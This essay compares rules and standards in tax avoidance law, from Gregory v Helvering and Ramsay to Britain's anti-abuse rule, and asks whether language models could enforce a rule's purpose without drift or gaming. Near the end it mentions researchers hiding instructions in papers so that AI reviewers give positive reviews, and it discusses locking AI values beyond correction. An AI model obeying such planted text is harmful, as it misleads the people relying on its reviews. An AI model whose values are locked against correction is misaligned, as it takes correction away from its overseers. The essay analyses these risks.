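In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned United Mortgage, an American company that held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the shares and keep the money. If United had transferred them directly to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend. The US Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) describes what she did instead.

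1. On 18 September she set up a new company, Averill.
2. Three days later United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to her.
3. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, which had done no other business, and received the Monitor shares.
4. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, after deducting their cost.

Shareholders owed no tax on shares they received under a "plan of reorganization". A transfer of assets from one company to another counted as a reorganization if the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. Gregory owned all of Averill, so the transfer met the definition, and the Board of Tax Appeals sided with her.

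In *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), the Second Circuit appeals court held that Congress might not have meant a statute to cover a transaction, even if the facts fitted the dictionary definition of every term in it.

The Supreme Court agreed. It accepted that people may reduce their taxes by lawful means, and it set her motive aside. It asked whether what she had done, apart from the tax saving, was what Congress had intended, and found that the operation had no business purpose. The decision departs less from the wording than people sometimes suppose, because the court could read "plan of reorganization" as a plan to reorganise a business.

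### The two loans in Ramsay

Later in 1935, in the Duke of Westminster's case, the House of Lords refused to look behind genuine documents to the substance of the transaction. In 1981 it took a different approach with Ramsay, a farming company that had gained £187,977 by selling its farm and bought a ready-made scheme to create a matching loss. *W.T. Ramsay Ltd v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1981) gives the steps, which are slightly simplified here.

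1. Ramsay bought a new company, Caithmead, for £185,034. It also made Caithmead two loans of £218,750 each, both at 11 per cent interest.
2. Ramsay had the right, once only, to lower the interest on one loan and raise it by the same amount on the other. It cut the first loan's rate to zero and raised the second's to 22 per cent.
3. The second loan was now worth much more. Ramsay sold it for £391,481, a gain of £172,731, and argued that this gain was tax-free because the loan was a simple debt.
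4. Caithmead bore the cost of buying back the second loan through a subsidiary, so its own shares lost most of their value.
5. Caithmead repaid the first loan in full. Ramsay then sold its Caithmead shares for £9,387, a loss of £175,647, which it set against the gain on the farm.

A finance house supplied the money for the loans and got it back at the end. The gain and the loss together left Ramsay only £2,916 worse off.

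Lord Wilberforce, who gave the main judgment in the House of Lords, accepted that every document was genuine. But he held that judges need not examine each step in isolation when the parties had planned them all as one transaction. Taken as a whole, the scheme had produced neither a gain nor a loss. The taxpayers argued that only Parliament should close such gaps. Wilberforce replied that "the courts are not obliged to stand still" while avoidance techniques improve, and that waiting for Parliament would lose tax, overload Parliament, or both.

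This scheme would also have failed on a careful reading of the wording. The Court of Appeal had already ruled against Ramsay, finding that the second loan was not a simple debt and that the gain on it was therefore taxable.

Wilberforce said he was not introducing a new principle, though one of the barristers called the approach revolutionary. Judges have disagreed about the Ramsay approach ever since. Freedman, in *Lord Hoffmann, Tax Law and Principles*, writes that it had moved away from reading laws by their purpose and towards a judge-made rule "of doubtful propriety". Lord Hoffmann helped correct this, but his distinction between commercial and legal concepts was in danger of becoming another formula, and it proved impractical. In 2025 the judges of the Supreme Court, which has replaced the House of Lords as the final court, disagreed about when and how the approach applies, according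 to Tax Journal. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, thinks the decision leaves the law unclear.

This looks like enforcer drift. Over about forty years, different judges have all tried to follow Parliament's purpose, but the way they look for it has changed several times.

### General anti-avoidance rules

Many countries include an instruction in their laws to disregard abusive schemes. Britain's is the "general anti-abuse rule" in the *Finance Act 2013*. An official or judge applies this rule in three stages.

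1. Was a tax advantage one of the main purposes of the arrangement?
2. Was the arrangement abusive? It was if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Relevant circumstances include whether the result fits the policy behind the tax law, whether any steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the aim was to exploit a shortcoming in the law.
3. If it was abusive, what adjustment to the tax would be just and reasonable?

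The double use of "reasonable" protects taxpayers, because even if a judge thinks a scheme unreasonable, the taxpayer is safe if a reasonable person could disagree. It also helps the taxpayer if the scheme followed an established practice that HMRC had accepted.

Parliament extended the UK's general anti-abuse rule to national insurance in 2014, so officials might now use it against employers who pay bonuses in wine to avoid contributions. The rule is unlikely to apply to a worker who pays into a pension to save tax.

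A fixed rule could include a clause like this, which would require a faithful enforcer to refuse abusive schemes. But two faithful enforcers could reach opposite results, because "reasonable" and "abusive" leave so much room for judgment. British courts must also take into account any official guidance on the rule if an advisory panel has approved the guidance. Officials can revise that guidance, which can change the rule's effect without an amendment to the Act.

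The British government chose a narrow rule because a broad one might have damaged the certainty that businesses need, according to its 2012 consultation, which TaxGuru reproduces. Hatjantonas (2012) doubted that the draft wording was strong enough to keep the rule narrow, and warned that it could gradually become more intrusive.

There isn't much evidence on whether general anti-avoidance rules reduce avoidance. Leung, Richardson and Taylor found in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance in China* (2019) that listed Chinese companies avoided less tax after China introduced such a rule in 2008. But China also cut its main company tax rate from 33 to 25 per cent that year, which made avoidance less profitable. The advisory panel for Britain's rule sided with HMRC in its first ruling, on a scheme that rewarded employees with gold, as International Tax Review's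 *Boost for HMRC after first GAAR ruling* reports. Such a ruling shows that the rule can catch a scheme, but nobody can count the schemes that advisers dropped because of the rule, or the new ones they designed to look reasonable.

### Certainty, equal treatment and official power

People who prefer rules usually object that standards are uncertain, so an honest company may give up a useful change. Suppose a reorganisation would save a company £50,000 in running costs, but there is a 10 per cent chance that officials will call it abusive and charge £600,000 in tax. The expected charge is £60,000, which is more than the saving, so the company keeps its old structure even though it has no interest in avoiding tax.

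In *Rules and Principles* (2002), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite disputed the general claim that rules give more certainty than principles. He agreed that they do when the conduct is simple and stable and little money is at stake. But he argued that principles give more certainty when conduct is complex, keeps changing and involves large sums, because people with a lot to gain will exploit each precise rule until the rules as a whole are unpredictable. He thought the most certain arrangement was a set of binding principles with rules that only illustrate them.

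John and Valerie Braithwaite compared nursing home inspections in Australia and the United States. In the early 1990s, Australian inspectors judged homes against 31 broad standards, while American inspectors worked through hundreds of specific rules. The Australians agreed with one another more often, partly because nobody can check hundreds of rules in one visit, so American inspectors each concentrated on different ones.

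This is good evidence that broad standards needn't produce arbitrary results. It is weaker evidence about tax, where a company can spend millions persuading a judge that its scheme is reasonable. The inspectors also shared a fairly clear idea of good care, whereas officials and taxpayers may disagree about what a tax law is for.

Standards can also lead officials to treat similar people differently. Lawsky (2024), in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, points out that some American courts strike down tax schemes that comply with the letter of the law while others uphold them, so two taxpayers who buy the same scheme can get different results. Public opinion may also affect rulings. A British practitioner wrote in Tax Journal (2016) that many lawyers with decades of experience in court sense that it subtly influences judges in avoidance cases. If so, similar cases may be decided differently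 at different times.

A standard also gives power to whoever applies it. In *Tax Avoidance*, Bloom (2016) argues that people should trust courts to carry out Parliament's intention. That trust is harder to justify under a fixed rule, because only the court could undo its own mistakes.

### Turning a standard into instructions

Computers might be able to combine the certainty of a rule with the flexibility of a standard. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett propose that lawmakers state only a general goal. A machine would predict what the goal requires in each situation and tell people before they act, using instructions the scholars call "microdirectives". If the goal were safe driving, for example, a car's dashboard might show a speed limit of 68 on a dry morning and 41 in fog.

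The driver wouldn't have to guess what a judge would later call reasonable. The goal could also be permanent while the instructions changed with the weather, the traffic and the brakes, so this looks like a promising design for a fixed rule.

But somebody has to make the goal precise enough for a machine to use. Working out the best speed in fog requires deciding how many hours of delay are worth one fewer death. Letting the machine set that figure means letting it make the law, but if lawmakers set it in advance, they have written a rule that may look wrong in fifty years.

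People can also manipulate the facts that the machine relies on. A company that uses a machine to calculate its tax would gain a lot by changing the facts that most affect the result, whereas a driver gains little by making the road look drier than it is, since he could crash.

Deciding cases by prediction can weaken people's reasons to obey the rules. Jonathan Choi (2026), a law professor, describes joint research on this problem that uses more than 200,000 Brazilian labour court cases. A program might decide whether a builder broke safety rules mainly from the firm's size and location, because those usually predict the answer. It may make fewer mistakes than a judge, but a careful builder in a district where violations are common gets little credit for being careful, so he has less reason to follow the rules.

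Lawsky stresses that some vagueness in a law is deliberate. Congress did not define "gift" completely, and someone who translates the tax code into a program can leave a blank for the user to fill in. The program does the arithmetic, but a person still has to decide whether £5,000 from an employer was a gift or wages, and much of the gaming will involve that decision.

Other ambiguities and errors are accidental, and a program can expose them. In 2017 Congress created a tax credit that, in some circumstances, people could claim only if someone's income was below the "exemption amount", but the same law set that amount at zero for 2018 to 2025. A literal enforcer would have refused the credit to everyone in those circumstances for eight years. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) fixed the mistake without waiting for Congress. Lawsky says simple tests on a computer version of the bill would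 have revealed it before the bill became law.

The same software could make inventing another tax scheme cost almost nothing, so Lawsky suggests that Congress might adopt a general anti-abuse standard that courts would have to apply. As it gets easier to search a law's wording for gaps, the law depends more on someone who can judge its purpose.

### How consistently language models judge

A language model could judge whether an action violates a rule's purpose, if its judgments were consistent. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested this consistency with 500 hard questions from real cases, each with arguments for two sides. The researchers asked leading models of the time each question several times in identical wording, using settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible. The models sometimes gave different answers about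 which side should win.

Engineers can probably fix this fault by making the computer perform the same calculation every time. Small changes in a question can also change the answer, which is harder to fix. Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* found that models' interpretations of legal language depended heavily on the phrasing of the question and the choice of model. A perfectly repeatable model would still be sensitive to phrasing, and a lawyer who knew this could choose the wording that won.

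Models can also be more consistent than people. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already tested on American federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported him. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges had done roughly the opposite. Such consistency would reduce unequal treatment, but it may not be what enforcing a rule's purpose requires, since a judge who sticks closely to precedent may fail to recognize what a new scheme is meant to do.

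Training a model on a narrow task helps. Choi and David Abrams trained models on 41,332 police stops that lawyers had classified as legally justified or not. Their best approach agreed with the lawyers 90.1 per cent of the time. When it could leave difficult cases to people, it classified 85 per cent of stops with 95 per cent accuracy. In a million stops, that would be about 42,500 mistakes and 150,000 cases for people to review. The officers who recorded these stops weren't writing for a model. If its classifications affected their careers, they would learn which descriptions it classified as justified.

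Later models reason much better than these, but better reasoning doesn't determine how a judge should read a law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) write in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that designers must choose between reading by text and reading by purpose. In January 2026, they thought AI systems couldn't yet do the moral reasoning that some purpose-based methods require, though they expected this to improve.

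### Keeping an interpreter the same

The interpretation of a rule drifts as human judges retire and their successors think differently. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI could remove this cause of drift. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do the relevant work at least as well as people. The paper concludes that such systems could preserve a detailed set of values, and run institutions that pursue them, for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

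Part of the argument is that computers can store information without gradual loss. If an institution keeps five copies of an AI system and each has a 1 per cent chance of an error at a given point, the chance that most of them are wrong there is only about 1 in 100,000. By comparing the copies often and repairing any that differ from the majority, the institution can keep the system unchanged almost indefinitely.

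An institution can preserve AI systems that know in detail what its founders wanted, and ask them about situations the founders never imagined. It then doesn't have to rely on a written constitution that later readers may misunderstand. A preserved system could still change as it learns, even if its stored file stays the same. The institution can prevent this by starting a fresh copy from the stored original for each case and discarding it afterwards.

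This is the strongest reason to think that a machine could enforce a purpose without drifting, but it assumes that the founders can build a system with the values they intended. Researchers can't yet do this reliably. A system with slightly wrong values would apply them just as steadily, and nobody could correct it without the power to change it, which the design was supposed to remove.

A fresh copy also contains no information about the world after its creation. If it has to judge a kind of company invented eighty years later, someone must explain the company to it, and whoever writes that explanation can influence the verdict.

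### Whether people can game the interpreter

An interpreter that is free to decide what a rule's purpose requires may read that purpose differently over time. If the rule's makers instead bind the interpreter to a written account of the purpose, people can search that account for gaps, just as they searched the rule.

Research on courts suggests that written instructions don't tightly constrain interpreters. Choi and Nina Mendelson studied canons, the traditional guidelines for reading statutes, in US Supreme Court opinions from 1791 to 2024. Canons went in and out of fashion, and in many or most cases canons supported both sides, with no clear order of priority. The Supreme Court mostly hears hard cases, so canons may settle more disputes in lower courts, although rich taxpayers will try to make their cases hard.

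Supporters of purpose-based enforcement can answer that an interpreter can use discretion without drifting. A decision about a new scheme isn't drift if the interpreter would have made the same decision on its first day, and an interpreter that restarts from a stored copy meets this test automatically. They can also say that a statement of purpose is harder to game than a precise definition. Someone who wants to get round a law that taxes real gains minus real losses has to suffer a real loss, which costs more than the tax it saves.

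Critics can reply that an unchanging interpreter is itself a fixed, though very complicated, test. It will sometimes accept an abusive scheme as honest, and it will accept that scheme every time. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1 abusive scheme in 1,000, each attempt costs £5,000, and a success saves a company £1 million. A single company would save only £1,000 per attempt on average, so it wouldn't try. But an adviser who could sell a successful scheme to 100 companies would create an average saving of £100,000 per attempt. A human court could overrule its mistaken decision. A machine could do so only if its judgments were allowed to change, which would also allow them to drift.

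As Hart pointed out, the makers of a rule may never have decided how much of one goal they would give up for another. In that case, the interpreter has no original answer to preserve. Keeping to its first-day answer would make its rulings consistent, but that answer would come from the machine rather than the makers.

Critics are right that no interpreter can be completely free of both drift and gaming, but the amount of each matters. Enforcing purpose should make gaming much slower, because scheme designers would have to fool an interpreter that checks for tricks instead of just finding a gap in a definition. Institutions can make this harder by charging for failed attempts, preventing people from practising on the interpreter, and requiring several interpreters to agree. If three interpreters each wrongly accept 1 abusive scheme in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will accept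 only one in a million. Models trained on similar material tend to make similar mistakes, however, so the real rate would be higher.

People would then put more effort into persuading the interpreter. Argument isn't gaming when it helps the interpreter see the facts or the purpose more clearly. RPC's *Tribunal accepts taxpayers' Ramsay argument and allows their appeals* (2025) describes a 2025 case in which taxpayers used the Ramsay approach themselves. Money had moved in a circle to create tax losses, and HMRC wanted to tax some of the licence fees that were part of that circle. The tribunal agreed with the taxpayers that the fees weren't income. That seems a fair use of the principle, since a judge who ignores artificial losses should ignore artificial income too.

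Argument becomes gaming when it works for reasons unrelated to the rule's purpose. If a scheme is allowed whenever the interpreter is convinced that it's honest, someone can defeat the rule by arguing persuasively for an abusive scheme. A factory owner might exaggerate the cost of safety equipment, knowing that whoever judges whether the factory's precautions are "reasonable" can't check, though an outright lie would be evasion rather than gaming. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that researchers had hidden instructions in their papers, such as to give only positive reviews, in case reviewers used AI to read them.

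Lawyers have always tried to work out what persuades a particular judge, but they get only one hearing, and the judge may notice what they are doing. If a machine interprets the rule's purpose instead, someone with a copy of it could test arguments on it in private and present only the one that wins.
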